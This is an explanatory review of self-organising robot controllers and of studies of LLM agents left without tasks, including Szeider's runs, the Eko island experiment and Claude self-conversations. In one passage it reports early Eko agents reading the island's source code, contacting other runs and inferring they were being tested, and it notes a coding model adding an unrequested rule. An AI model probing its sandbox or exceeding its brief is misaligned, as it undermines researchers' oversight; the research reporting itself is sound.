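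Der's rule instead reduces what he calls the time-loop error. When the next reading arrives, the program calculates which previous reading would have made the model predict the new one exactly. The time-loop error is the squared distance between this reconstructed reading and the real one. Suppose the real reading was 0.1, with $c=0.5$ and $h=0$, and the model expects the joint to go wherever the command sends it. The model predicts 0.05, but the next reading is 0.15. The model would have predicted 0.15 only from an earlier reading of about 0.3, so the reconstruction is off by 0.2 and the time-loop error is 0.04. With $c=1$ and the same prediction error of 0.1, the reconstruction would be off by only 0.1 and the time-loop error would be 0.01. The rule therefore raises $c$ a little. The program also updates the self-model to improve its next prediction.

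Hesse, Martius and colleagues (2009), in *A Sensor-Based Learning Algorithm for the Self-Organization of Robot Behavior*, write the rule for any number of sensors as

$$E=\xi^{\mathsf T}(LL^{\mathsf T})^{-1}\xi,\qquad \Delta c=-\varepsilon\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial c}.$$

Here $\xi$ lists the prediction errors, $\varepsilon$ is the learning rate, and $L$ is a matrix that shows how strongly each predicted reading depends on each current one ($\mathsf T$ swaps a matrix's rows and columns). With one sensor, $E$ is just $\xi^2/L^2$, so it falls if the robot becomes more predictable or more sensitive. For the single joint, the updates come to

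$$\Delta c=\varepsilon E\left(\frac1c-2xy\right),\qquad \Delta h=-2\varepsilon E\,y,$$

if $\varepsilon$ absorbs a factor of 2.

While the joint barely moves, $xy$ is close to zero and $c$ rises. Once $c$ exceeds 1, rest becomes unstable and small movements grow. With $c=1.2$, a reading of 0.01 leads to 0.012 and then to 0.0144. Large movements push tanh towards its limits, where the command hardly responds to the sensor, and the term $-2xy$ lowers $c$ again. If $h$ stays at zero, the two terms balance at a $c$ of about 1.19. This fits the simulations by Hesse and colleagues, in which the response strength usually settled slightly above the critical value. Both updates contain $E$ as a factor, so a joint that was never disturbed would never start to move.

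The threshold $h$ keeps the joint from settling on one side. With $c$ above 1, the joint has two resting positions, one positive and one negative, like the tanh unit used earlier to illustrate strict hysteresis. In the positive position $y$ is positive, so $h$ falls until that position disappears and the joint jumps to the negative one. Then $h$ rises until the joint jumps back. *Information driven self-organization of complex robotic behaviors* (2013) calls this a self-induced hysteresis oscillation. The paper's learning rule maximises predictive information, the information that past readings carry about future ones. For a single sensor, this gives the same dynamics as homeokinesis apart from the speed of learning, so an observer could not tell from the movement alone which of the two quantities the designer had chosen.

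Hesse and colleagues tested homeokinesis on a simulated snake made of ten heavy spheres. A motor force acted only on the head and was too weak to drag the body in any direction the head might take. For about three minutes of simulated time, the head made small sideways movements while the tail swayed. The controller then amplified the swaying, and the whole snake began to spin stiffly about its centre. A collision with a wall, which was a brief disturbance rather than a regime shift, slowed the spinning, but it later returned to its earlier frequency.

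Der put a simulated four-legged "dog" inside three square barriers, each higher than the last. It first lay still because the feedback was too weak to move its legs. After about an hour it had reached the outer barrier, and some minutes later it climbed out. Der stresses that the dog has no aim of getting over anything and often turns back, although the climb looks like an escape. None of its movements lasted, because the rule keeps changing the controller. In a humanoid version, Der added a second network to store movements, and after 10 to 20 hours the robot had fewer kinds of movement and each lasted longer.

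### Differential extrinsic plasticity

Der and Martius (2015), in *A novel plasticity rule can explain the development of sensorimotor intelligence*, start from an idea of the psychologist Donald Hebb, often summarised as "cells that fire together wire together". Their own version is "chaining together what changes together". The rule is

$$\tau\,\dot C_{ij}=\Big(\sum_k M_{ik}\,\dot x'_k\Big)\dot x_j-C_{ij}.$$

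$C_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from sensor $j$ to motor $i$, and a dot means a rate of change. $\dot x_j$ is how fast the reading of sensor $j$ is changing now, and $\dot x'_k$ is how fast the reading of sensor $k$ changes a moment later. The matrix $M$ is an inverse model, which translates that later change into the motor change that would normally have caused it. In the simplest robots, $M$ just matches each motor to the sensor on the same joint. The last term makes old connections fade, and $\tau$ sets how quickly.

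If somebody nudges the elbow of a resting robot, the elbow's sensor reading might rise at 0.2 per second and, a moment later, at 0.3. The inverse model treats the later rise as if the elbow's motor had produced it. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.06, so the connection from the elbow's sensor to its motor grows. An older rule, differential Hebbian learning, uses the actual change in the motor command instead of the later rise. The command does not change during the nudge, so the product is zero and the robot learns nothing.

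A connection of this size would be far too weak to move an arm. The program therefore rescales the connections before using them, so that their overall strength is always about $\kappa$, a number set by the designer. If $\kappa$ is too small, every movement dies away. If it is large enough, the robot amplifies the nudge, and if it is very large, the movement becomes chaotic. Rest is therefore unstable at useful values of $\kappa$, but a robot whose connections are all zero still needs a first push. The rule has no random component. A humanoid robot got its push by falling onto the floor, and after a long series of other movements it crawled forwards.

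Der and Martius compared the two rules on a simulated six-legged robot. The older rule could not leave zero by itself, so they copied the DEP robot's connections into it after 10 seconds. At 45 seconds they gave each robot a strong physical disturbance, and only the DEP robot changed its movement. The comparison used one run per rule, but it supports their claim that responses from outside the controller keep DEP exploring.

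### Why a movement can sustain itself

If the readings of two joints trace out a circle in equal steps, each pair of readings is the previous pair turned by a fixed angle. Averaged over a full circle, the products of later and earlier velocities form a matrix that turns any pair of readings by that same angle. A controller with this matrix as its connections commands the position that was coming next anyway, so the movement produces the connections that drive it.

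The argument works for any angle, so many rhythms could sustain themselves. Der and Martius prove this only for small, idealised movements without outside forces, but often saw a similar pattern in their robots. They describe such movements as metastable attractors, meaning the robot settles into one for a while and may later leave it.

These attractors belong to the controller, the body and the surroundings together. In one simulation, a seated robot with its hands on the cranks of a wheel learned to turn it only if the wheel was heavy enough for its momentum to push back on the arms. Sándor, Nowak and colleagues (2018), in *Kick Control*, match three kinds of attractor to the visible behaviour of their wheeled robots. The robot stands still at a fixed point, travels in a definite way on a repeating cycle, and moves irregularly on a chaotic attractor. A short command can "kick" the robot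 from one attractor to another.

### Changing what the arm holds

Der and Martius (2017), in *Self-Organized Behavior Generation for Musculoskeletal Robots*, tried the rule on a real robot arm with nine working artificial muscles, each a motor that winds up a tendon attached to a spring. Each sensor reading combines the tendon's length with the compression of its spring, so anything the arm holds affects the readings by pulling on the arm. The controller also receives a copy of every reading from half a second earlier, which favours rhythmic movement. The time constant $\tau$ was 1 second. Der and Martius divided one factor in the rule by the square of the speed at which the readings change, so that small movements would still have an effect and the arm would pause less.

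Every run started with all connections at zero. In four of them, the researchers changed something while the arm was moving:

| Change | Movement before | Movement afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter string on a hanging weight, at 66 s | Circular swinging, from about 33 s | Swinging broke down at once |
| Wheel reversed by hand, at 40 s and 71 s | Steady turning, from 7 s | Turning in the new direction each time |
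| Arm guided through a new wiping movement, from 11 s to 22 s | Wiping that slowly drifted | New movement for a few seconds, then drift |
| Camera turned by 90 degrees | A stable rhythm | A stop, then a different rhythm after about 15 s |

In the camera run, the controller also received the position of the arm's tip in the image. Turning the camera therefore changed what the readings meant while the arm and its muscles stayed the same.

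Only the wheel returned to its earlier movement, and that was because somebody pushed it back. Der and Martius do not report lengthening the string again or returning the camera to an earlier angle, so it is unclear whether the old rhythms would have come back.

The best hint of hysteresis in the strict sense comes from the wheel. After the first reversal, the arm apparently kept turning the wheel in the new direction for 31 seconds, until the second reversal. A controller that averaged its recent input with a time constant of 1 second would have lost all trace of the push long before then. The same arm and wheel could therefore sustain two movements, and history determined which one occurred. If this is hysteresis, some of it could come from the body, because friction in the tendons keeps this arm from returning to its original pose when a series of commands is reversed.

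With a half-filled bottle attached, the arm mostly shook it along its long axis, whether the bottle was horizontal or vertical. Der and Martius write that the robot may be said to recognise the object. The arm does respond differently to different objects, but this doesn't by itself show recognition, since a marble also moves differently in bowls of different shapes. The horizontal and vertical bottles were tested in separate runs, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when one object replaces another.

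### What the two rules optimise

The intrinsic reward in homeokinesis is the negative of the time-loop error. The rule covers only one step ahead. It uses how a different $c$ would have changed the error for the current reading, but leaves out the new readings that the changed controller will lead to. The error is therefore not guaranteed to fall over a whole run.

DEP is harder to classify, but among the learning agents so far it comes closest to having no objective. The robot has no fixed score to improve, because the products of velocities change as it moves, and its movement depends on the connections. If the products stayed fixed at values $P_{ij}$, the rule would be gradient descent on $\frac12\sum_{ij}(C_{ij}-P_{ij})^2$, the squared distance between the connections and those products, but any rule that moves numbers towards a target can be written this way. The formula also doesn't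 rank crawling above swaying.

The designers still influence what the robot does. The six-legged robot usually swayed or jumped on the spot until Der and Martius gave it delayed sensor readings and set a few entries of $M$ by hand to link the movements of its legs. It then began to walk within seconds. The length of the sensor delay sets the arm's preferred frequency.

The rule also gives no way to specify a particular movement. Birrell, Abdulali and Iida (2022), in *Reach Space Analysis of Baseline Differential Extrinsic Plasticity Control*, say that nobody had yet used the rule successfully to control intentional behaviour, and that its dynamics are poorly understood. *DEP-RL* (2022) uses DEP for exploration and leaves the task to an ordinary reinforcement-learning policy. The policy's interventions also push DEP out of rhythms it would otherwise stay in.

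### Learning only under stress

Both rules change the controller all the time. In *Learning Beyond Optimization*, Ran (2026) argues that a system without an objective should not do this, because it cannot tell a passing fluctuation from a lasting problem. Ran's alternative keeps the connections fixed until an internal signal called stress has been high enough to justify a change.

The model is a network whose state changes under its own connections and random noise. At each step it calculates a "badness" $B$ between 0 and 1, which is high when the state is moving more slowly than it used to and is also not staying near any consistent pattern. Stress is a running average of badness:

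$$Z_{t+1}=(1-\lambda)Z_t+\lambda B_t.$$

Suppose $\lambda=0.01$, stress starts at 0 and learning begins when stress passes 0.5. Ten steps with a badness of 0.8 raise stress only to about 0.08, and it takes 98 such steps to start learning. The connections then move gradually towards a matrix of how the parts of the state have recently varied together. Learning adds to badness while it lasts, and it stops early if stress does not fall enough. Normally it cannot start again until stress has dropped below a second, lower threshold. Between the two thresholds, whether the system is ready to learn depends on whether stress has risen from below the lower one or fallen from above the upper one, so Ran has built in hysteresis in the strict sense.

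Ran compares this model with one that learns at every step. In the stress-gated version, the overall strength of the connections stays level for long periods and then shifts. Badness and stress peak near the start of each learning episode and fall over the next few hundred steps. The version that always learns has neither pattern.

These results are weaker than they look. The level periods are inevitable, since the connections cannot change while learning is off. Ran also lines up the episodes on the moments when learning starts, which is usually when stress has just become high, so we should expect a peak there. Badness may later fall partly because the added penalty ends. The version that always learns has no such moments, so Ran lines it up on arbitrary steps. A fairer control would line it up on the steps where its stress crosses the same threshold. Another control would open the gate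 as usual but leave the connections unchanged, to see whether stress falls anyway.

Although Ran presents the model as learning without an explicit objective, the designer defined a score called badness, and the system ends a learning episode if the score's running average does not improve. The score can miss a lasting failure because it compares the current speed with the system's recent past, so a state that has been stuck for long enough may no longer count as slow.

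The model has no body or surroundings, and Ran did not test it under a regime shift. Ran proposes a third warning sign, movement that the system cannot reverse, but leaves it out of the simulation. Belikov plans to use the environment to create the pressure to change instead, by limiting resources so that otherwise stable patterns of behaviour would be impossible to sustain. Belikov has not yet reported results.

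## Language-model agents given no task

Developers had already trained the language models in these studies with objectives, so the agents lacked a task only during the run. They could carry information from one step to the next only as text, either in the session record or in notes they had saved.

A language model produces text only when a program calls it. To observe an agent without a task, researchers have to write a program that keeps calling the model and a prompt that describes its situation. Either the program or the prompt may give the agent a goal that the researchers did not intend.

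### Eighteen runs of ten cycles

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) tested six models from four companies. Szeider describes the study as the first to systematically document unprompted behaviour in LLM agents. In the prompt, Szeider told each agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. Each model had three runs of ten cycles. In each cycle, the model reasoned, used its tools and finished with a private note to itself. The program then called it again with the full history. The tools let the agent store and search short memories and send messages to a human operator, who replied but did not start conversations.

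Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven, the agent gave itself a project and worked through it. In four, it ran experiments on its own behaviour. In the other seven, it developed philosophical ideas about its own nature.

| Model | Temperature | Project | Experiments on itself | Philosophy | Messages to operator per run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
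| o3 | 0.1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7.7 |

One of the o3 agents chose to study ant colonies. An existing algorithm finds good routes by imitating the scent trails ants leave, and the agent proposed adding a "negative pheromone" to mark bad routes. It worked out equations for this and wrote a simulation. It could not run the code, so it went through the steps in text, listed four bugs and planned to fix them.

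### How one agent found its subject

A Gemini agent spent its first cycles asking the operator what it was for. The operator answered that the purpose was to observe what emerges when an agent can investigate whatever interests it, and that the agent had to set its own goals. The agent then chose "emergence" as its first topic and asked for examples. It was particularly interested in a comparison between its own situation and consciousness arising from neurons. By the seventh cycle, it had combined its notes into a description of itself.

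The agent then tested whether it could predict its own behaviour. It predicted that it would begin the ninth cycle by messaging the operator about predictability in complex systems, but it began by reading its description of itself. It accepted that the prediction had failed and attributed the failure to a strong pull to consult its core identity before acting. For the next test, it predicted only that it would start with a memory tool and not a message.

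The failure has a simpler explanation. According to the prompt, the agent has memories that persist between cycles, so looking them up first is an obvious habit. The agent's report of a pull is weak evidence of anything more, because the agent wrote it after acting and could have inferred the motive from the record. The new prediction was also much easier to get right, since it covered a whole category of actions.

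The operator's answers also affected one of the Opus runs. The agent had drawn a connection with Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern the limits of formal proof. When the operator challenged this connection, the agent turned from philosophical analogies to scientific theories. Near the end, it asked what would count as winning in their interaction. The operator replied that the interaction was not an infinite game, "since I'm mortal", and the agent ended the run by reflecting on how finitude creates meaning.

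### How stable the patterns are

Szeider says that some models adopt a single pattern deterministically, but three runs are too few to show that. A model with an 80% chance of starting a project in each run would still start one in all three runs about half the time ($0.8^3=0.51$).

There is better evidence that the choice of model makes some difference. If the 18 labels were assigned at random, any one model would have about a 9% chance of getting three of the same kind. Three of the six models did, which is unlikely to be luck. However, Szeider describes no independent rater or fixed scoring rule for sorting the runs, and some runs are hard to classify. For example, the Grok agent with a project was building a simulation of emotions with philosophical undertones.

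The repeated runs are also less independent than they may seem, because all three runs of a model started from the same prompt and all six models ran at a temperature of 0.2 or below. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, and at 0 the model takes the most probable one. Three similar runs may therefore show how a model responds to that prompt more than how it behaves without a task. Grok, however, followed a different pattern each time at a temperature of 0. Small early differences, perhaps in the operator's replies or the provider's computation, can apparently lead to very different activities later. Running each model with several prompts and at higher temperatures would give a better idea of its usual behaviour.

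The prompt suggests what to do. It describes the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and includes an instruction to choose proactively what to explore. It describes little besides the cycles, the memories and the operator, so the agent's own situation is the most obvious subject. The program also used a "reflection and plan" template to pass each cycle's output to the next, although Szeider treats the loops of reflection and planning that appeared in every run as spontaneous.

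Conversation with the operator may have pushed agents in the same direction. None of the nine runs by the three models that sent the most messages became a project, while seven of the other nine runs did. Discussing themselves with a person may make agents more interested in the subject, or agents already inclined to philosophy may ask more questions. Repeating the runs with no operator, or with the same fixed replies for every agent, could separate these explanations.

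### The models rate their own experience

After the tenth cycle, Szeider asked for a self-report on a scale from 1 (no experience) to 10 (experience as rich as a mature human's). Each of the 18 histories went to all six models, giving 108 ratings. A model often received a history that another model had written, and answered as though the history were its own.

Given their own histories, GPT-5, o3 and Grok rated themselves 1.0 on average. Opus averaged 5.3, and Gemini and Sonnet each averaged 8.3. Different models' ratings of the same histories correlated only weakly (0.23). Across all the histories, the average rating ranged from 1.6 for GPT-5 to 6.9 for Sonnet.

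The ratings also depended on the history the model was given. On the same question, Grok averaged 1.0 with its own histories and 9.3 with Sonnet's. If the ratings described a lasting property of Grok, swapping the histories should not have changed them by more than eight points. Grok was more likely continuing the character it found in the text. The history might instead change what the model experiences, but we can't check that from these ratings.

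### Thirty hours on an island

Szeider's agents had almost nothing to act on except their own notes. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave agents, which they call Eko, a simulated body and an island. Thirteen of them ran for 30 hours each on Claude Opus 4.7, through Claude Code, an assistant normally used for programming. The island has twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and platforms of various heights, the tallest called the Spire. An agent receives the position and shape of every object as text. It can walk, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw things.

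Every session started with the message "Begin". If the agent stopped, the program prompted it to continue doing whatever it wanted. Every hour, the program cleared the session and returned the objects to their starting positions. The agent kept only its files, including a log of events and a collection of knowledge and techniques.

One agent tried to reach the top of the Spire in its first hour and failed. It had recorded that the rock could not be placed, but it later tried placing it from higher up and succeeded. It jumped from the rock and fell short, then added two cubes and reached the top. Nobody had told the agent to climb the Spire, but it kept trying to reach the top while changing its method, which fits the definition of goal-directed behaviour used here. The same agent later threw the ring into the sea by accident and built a heart of cubes as a memorial to it. In later hours,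 it used the ring as a basketball hoop and bowled the rock at cubes set up as pins.

Another agent tried to juggle two cubes and recorded 50 successful cycles in 2.4 seconds. It then noticed that a thrown cube took about 2.6 seconds to come down, so its program must have been grabbing the cubes again just after releasing them. The agent cancelled its record and tried again under stricter rules.

Agent 12 was less varied, making a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions. The figures included an anchor, a butterfly and a sailboat. At the start of a session, it read the list of figures it had already made and chose something new. It never stood on a raised platform. Eight of the 13 agents reached the Spire, one of them only in its last hour.

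In Szeider's runs, no agent asked for more capabilities or tried to continue beyond its session, though the agents had few means of doing either. Early Eko agents had more means, and before Cloos and colleagues isolated them, some read the island's source code or found other runs and began interacting with them. Some worked out from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment and wrote notes about what it might be testing.

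### A throw that the designers did not expect

A cube thrown straight up from the ground cannot reach the top of the Spire, even at full speed. It goes much higher when an agent throws it in the middle of a jump. Cloos and colleagues say in their main account that six agents discovered this technique, but they attribute it to seven in their list of what the agents recorded in memory.

One agent tested the effect. A cube thrown from the ground reached a height of about 8.8, while one thrown at the same speed during a rising jump reached 25.6. The agent reasoned that if a cube inherits the thrower's velocity, a throw made while falling should go less high, and that throw reached about 8.1.

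The designers had not known that their island allowed this. GPT-5.5, the OpenAI model they used to write the island's code, had added a rule, without being asked, that passes part of the thrower's velocity to the thrown object. The agents therefore discovered a real rule of their world by experiment, though it also holds in ordinary physics.

The agents' explanations were not always good. One agent compared measurements that were not comparable and concluded that the ring flew further because of its aerodynamic shape, but the simulation has no air.

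### What the experience was worth

Cloos and colleagues then gave the 13 agents four tasks, each for one hour in a fresh copy of the island. Another 13 agents, with the same model but empty memory files, attempted the same tasks.

| Result | After 30 hours | No experience |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agents that built more than two five-cube towers | 8 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Most five-cube towers built by one agent | 16 | 6 |
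| Average number of objects put on the Spire | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Agents that failed to throw a cube onto the Spire | 3 of 13 | More than half |

On the remaining task, building the tallest single tower, the two groups had similar scores. Two experienced agents stacked only four cubes, fewer than any inexperienced agent.

The twelve original cubes are enough for only two towers of five. To build more, an agent has to know that throwing the rock hard enough creates new cubes. Cloos and colleagues erased every mention of this technique from one agent's files, then ran the original and edited versions five times each on every task. The average number of towers fell from six to two, while the scores on the other three tasks did not change. They also erased the mid-jump throw from another agent's files. That agent then took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a cube on the Spire, but it put more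 objects there in the separate carrying task, probably because it went back to placing them by hand.

Some memories hurt performance. A third agent had recorded that placing cubes did not stack them reliably and that it should throw them instead. It built taller towers without this false belief.

These edits are stronger evidence than a correlation because they change part of the agent's stored state and show which ability changes as a result. The edits cover only three agents, which the researchers selected, and the five repeats reuse the same memories. Still, they show that written notes carried some of the benefit from one session to the next.

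The comparison does not show that play was necessary for the benefit, because the comparison group had no experience of the island. Any activity that led to accurate notes might have helped as much. One inexperienced agent even discovered the rock technique during its test. It built two towers, decided that this was the maximum and went exploring. After moving the rock, it noticed an extra cube, investigated, and ended up with five towers. A third group, told to spend 30 hours systematically testing the island, would show whether free activity has any advantage.

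### Where the curiosity came from

The agents' instructions included a personality file called SOUL.md, which described an agent that was "naturally curious", got bored easily and loved exploring and learning. The system prompt instructed the agent to embody this personality. On the project page, also titled *Is this Machine Playing?*, the team describes an agent with "a curious disposition and no goal". The distinction is reasonable for particular activities, such as inventing bowling, because a curious disposition doesn't require them. But an agent that explores after reading this file is also following its instructions. UNN's *AI agents were left alone without any tasks* raises the same point.

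To test the file's influence, Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without it and with a much shorter system prompt. They found no clear difference in the range of activities, which is evidence that Claude does not need to be called curious to explore the island. However, with only five runs and a fixed list of activities, they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The shorter prompt also left other suggestions in place. The template for the knowledge file included an instruction to record techniques that would guide the agent's future behaviour, a label for hypotheses, and a prompt for what would confirm or refute each one. Cloos and colleagues count an activity as an experiment when the agent states a hypothesis, tests it and records a discovery. The template asked for much of this, so the format of the notes may explain the experiments as much as the model's curiosity does.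 Giving agents a plain text file for their notes would be a better test.

The program also kept the agents from remaining idle for long. Cloos and colleagues found that after a few hours in one session, agents became less active and often fell into idling loops, and they introduced the hourly resets partly to prevent this. Even with the resets, some agents rested by answering each request to continue with a single full stop. Their conclusion that Eko did not simply wait or repeat one behaviour therefore applies to the model together with its hourly restarts. It doesn't show what one uninterrupted session would look like after 30 hours.

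Five agents using GPT-5.5 and five using Kimi K2.6 engaged in a much narrower range of activities than the Claude agents, despite having the same curious personality, file and island. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, and as a group they spent more time resting or working on their files than the Claude agents did. Each of these models ran through a different coding assistant, so the difference in behaviour could come from the model or the assistant.

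An agent's surroundings also seem to affect what it does without a task. Szeider's Claude agents wrote about their own nature, while the later Claude agents on the island mostly climbed, built and threw things. Szeider's GPT-5 agents worked intensively on projects, whereas the GPT-5.5 agents on the island did comparatively little. The model versions differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is evidence against treating a tendency toward philosophy or projects as a fixed trait that appears whenever a model has no task.

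Some other simulations give their agents a goal more directly. In Emergence World (2026), the designers told the agents to survive, although it is often reported as a case of agents left alone. If such an agent looks for resources or avoids danger, it may simply be following that instruction. The same behaviour would mean much more in an agent that had no such instruction. Cloos and colleagues draw a similar contrast with *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025), where one stage of the program explicitly prompts the agent to generate a task. The designers therefore require the agent to have a task, although they let it choose which one.

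### Whether the agents were playing

Cloos and colleagues define play by four features of behaviour. The agents make up unnecessary rules, return to activities in new forms, treat objects as something else, and pursue goals that they readily change or give up. The researchers do not claim to know whether the agents enjoy playing or what mechanism inside the model produces this behaviour.

Another model, Claude Opus 5, also scored the four features in runs by three Claude models. The Opus 4.7 agents scored about five times as high as those using the smaller Haiku 4.5. Each score is a sum over episodes, so an agent can score higher by doing more things, even if each one is no more playful.

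Cloos and colleagues argue that the agents cannot just be replaying examples memorised in training, since the island was new and the agents learned facts about it. This argument is convincing for the facts, but weaker for the agents' choice to play basketball or build a memorial, because people have written a great deal about both. A model can apply familiar human activities to unfamiliar objects without having whatever makes children or animals play.

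In an interview for ČT24's *AI krabi prozkoumávali svůj virtuální svět. Chovali se jako zvídavé děti*, Cloos went further than the paper. He said the improvement on later tasks was causal evidence that this play shares some underlying mechanisms with human and animal play. The improvement shows that experience helps with later tasks in both cases, but different mechanisms can produce the same benefit. Here the improvement depended on sentences in a file and disappeared when they were erased. Eunice Yiu, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was impressed by the study. UNN reports from her comments to *MIT Technology Review* that she thinks the models may be playing but that the paper does not establish it, and that she would like more evidence about the cognitive functions involved.

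### Changes during a run

Neither study includes a regime shift. The hourly reset on the island moves the objects back, but the rules stay the same, and the agent gets five minutes' warning. Szeider exchanged models after the tenth cycle, which changed the agent but not its environment.

Agent 12 gives some idea of what might happen if the rules did change. It recorded as "verified" that jumping produced only a tiny lift and was useless for climbing, and advised its future self not to waste time trying it again. Jumping worked for the other agents, but agent 12 never used it to reach a platform, either in its 30 hours or in the tests afterwards. By contrast, the zebrafish that give up swimming try again within about a minute.

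A memory like this could produce hysteresis in the strict sense. If jumping works at first and the designers gradually weaken it, an agent that relies on jumping will soon fail to reach a platform and can correct its notes. If jumping starts out useless and gradually improves, an agent that has dismissed it will not collect the evidence needed to correct that belief, however slowly the improvement comes. The two agents could then hold opposite beliefs at the same jumping strength. The effect would not be inevitable, since the agent that had dismissed placing the rock did try it again.

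The island would make this easy to test. Halfway through a run, the designers could remove the rule that passes the thrower's velocity to the cube, then restore it some hours later. The notes would show when each agent detected the changes, and its throws would show whether its behaviour changed at the same time. Some of the agents should have no record of the rule, which would help separate a response to the change from ordinary drift in behaviour.

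Nobody has tested what happens in these settings when a task arrives during free activity. Cloos and colleagues gave their tasks at the start of a new session, after the previous activity had ended. An agent building a monument might finish it before starting a requested task, or drop it immediately and perhaps return to it afterwards. An experiment to test this would need to give the task without warning and include a comparison group that is interrupted for the same length of time but given no task.

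Szeider and Cloos and colleagues also did not examine the models' internal activity. They used the models through online services and recorded text and actions. The text includes reasoning and memories, but a stated intention may differ from what in the network led to the action. Kimi K2.6 has openly available weights, so researchers could run it on the island themselves and record its internal activity as the model switches from one behaviour to another.

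## Copies of a language model talking to each other

A program can connect two copies of one language model and pass each copy's messages to the other. Each copy then responds only to text that the same model produced, whereas Szeider's agents could write to a human operator and the agents on the island could throw cubes. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran such conversations with Claude Opus 4 and described them in May 2025 in the model's system card, the report it publishes alongside a new model.

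### Claude Opus 4 and "spiritual bliss"

The prompts were short and open, for example "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most of the conversations had turned to themes such as cosmic unity. Many conversations included Sanskrit, strings of emoji, or empty space to represent silence. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reported that it emerged without any training intended to produce it.

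Across 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared in every one, with an average of 96 uses. "Eternal" appeared in all but one, with an average of 54. A few extreme cases inflate some of the other averages. For example, the spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per conversation, but one conversation contained 2,725 of them, about nine-tenths of the total.

Anthropic's system card says only that "most" conversations had turned to spiritual themes by turn 30. Its figure of 90–100% refers to the earlier talk about consciousness. Later writers have overstated how often the spiritual bliss state occurred. *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state*, an online discussion thread, puts it at about 100% of open-ended conversations, and Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, put it at more than 90%.

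The state also appeared in automated safety tests that gave Claude a specific job or role, where about 13% of conversations reached it within 50 turns. In one, an automated auditor was trying to elicit dangerous behaviour, and Claude began by planning a criminal network but ended with a few short lines about emptiness in the style of Zen Buddhism. These cases began in different ways, so they are better evidence of an attractor than the free conversations, which all started from nearly the same prompt, although most of the test conversations did not reach the state within 50 turns.

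When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation, they did so after about 7 turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically stopped before the spiritual part. Reaching that part therefore depended partly on a program that kept prompting the copies for messages after they would have stopped.

### How newer Claude models compare

Anthropic later ran the same kind of experiment on several models and reported the results in its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). Each model had 200 conversations of 30 turns with a copy of itself. The opening instruction was some version of "You may act freely in this open-ended context". A dash in the table means that the card's text gives no figure for that result.

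| Model | Commonest topic | How conversations ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness (72%) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual bliss (32%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself (50%) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performative aspects of the exchange (46%) | Single emoji (57%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | Single emoji (66%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty (50%) | Circular talk about being unable to finish (55%) |

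Consciousness was also the most common topic for Opus 4. Spiritual bliss, which Anthropic identifies here by all-capitals affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, was absent from the 4.5 generation and later models. Opus 4.1 used an average of 1,306 emoji per conversation, compared with 37 for Mythos Preview and 0.2 for Opus 4.5.

The change in topic is smaller than it looks. Consciousness was the main topic in fewer than 5% of Mythos Preview's conversations, but half were mainly about its uncertainty over its own experience. Mythos Preview opened one of them by asking its copy for an unrehearsed answer about what its experience was like, which many readers would classify as a question about consciousness.

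Anthropic observed that all the models lacked direction. In some conversations, the copies began by inventing a small task or question but dropped it within a few turns. They then either signalled that they wanted to stop or began repeating themselves. By contrast, Szeider's agents pursued projects and the agents on the island built things, perhaps because they had tools and saved notes to return to.

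In one conversation, two copies of Mythos Preview wrote a sonnet together, then tried to say goodbye. One promised not to answer any further symbol and the other agreed to stop there, but the next message was a turtle emoji, because the program called the model again and it had to return something. The end states in the table may therefore mainly show what each model writes when it has nothing left to say but must still reply. Giving every model the option to end the conversation, as Anthropic did with Opus 4, would show how many of these end states remain.

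In another Anthropic test, a user sent Mythos Preview only the word "hi", again and again. The model commented on the pattern for about seven turns. Then it started some form of entertainment, often a serial story, and made it more elaborate over 50 to 100 turns, with climaxes at round numbers. Eventually its replies shrank to one or two emoji or a "hi". So escalation doesn't need a second copy, because a model can build on its own earlier messages.

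Two later system cards don't appear to contain a follow-up to the April comparison. The contents pages of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June) and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 (July) list no section on self-interactions.

### When the partner is a different model

A change of conversation partner is a change of environment for a model, like the second chessboard robot's switch from wandering to following.

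Ko and Geiping studied how models influence each other in debates on 20 controversial topics. One agent supported a statement and the other opposed it, and they exchanged arguments for 20 turns. The agents were copies of one model in self-play and different models in mixed play. The abstract mentions seven models, but the methods section lists ten. Because the agents had a set topic and usually a side to defend, the debates are not evidence of what models discuss when they can choose.

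Ko and Geiping tracked each debate with SBERT, a separate network that turns a text into 384 numbers, giving similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. They subtracted the average for each topic, so the remaining differences are mostly in how the models argue. The resulting "latent space" describes the messages, not the internal states of the models that wrote them.

In self-play, the debates started close together in this space, then each model's debates moved toward a separate region. The same happened when both agents had the neutral role of "discussant". Selected debates repeated with three random seeds ended in comparable regions.

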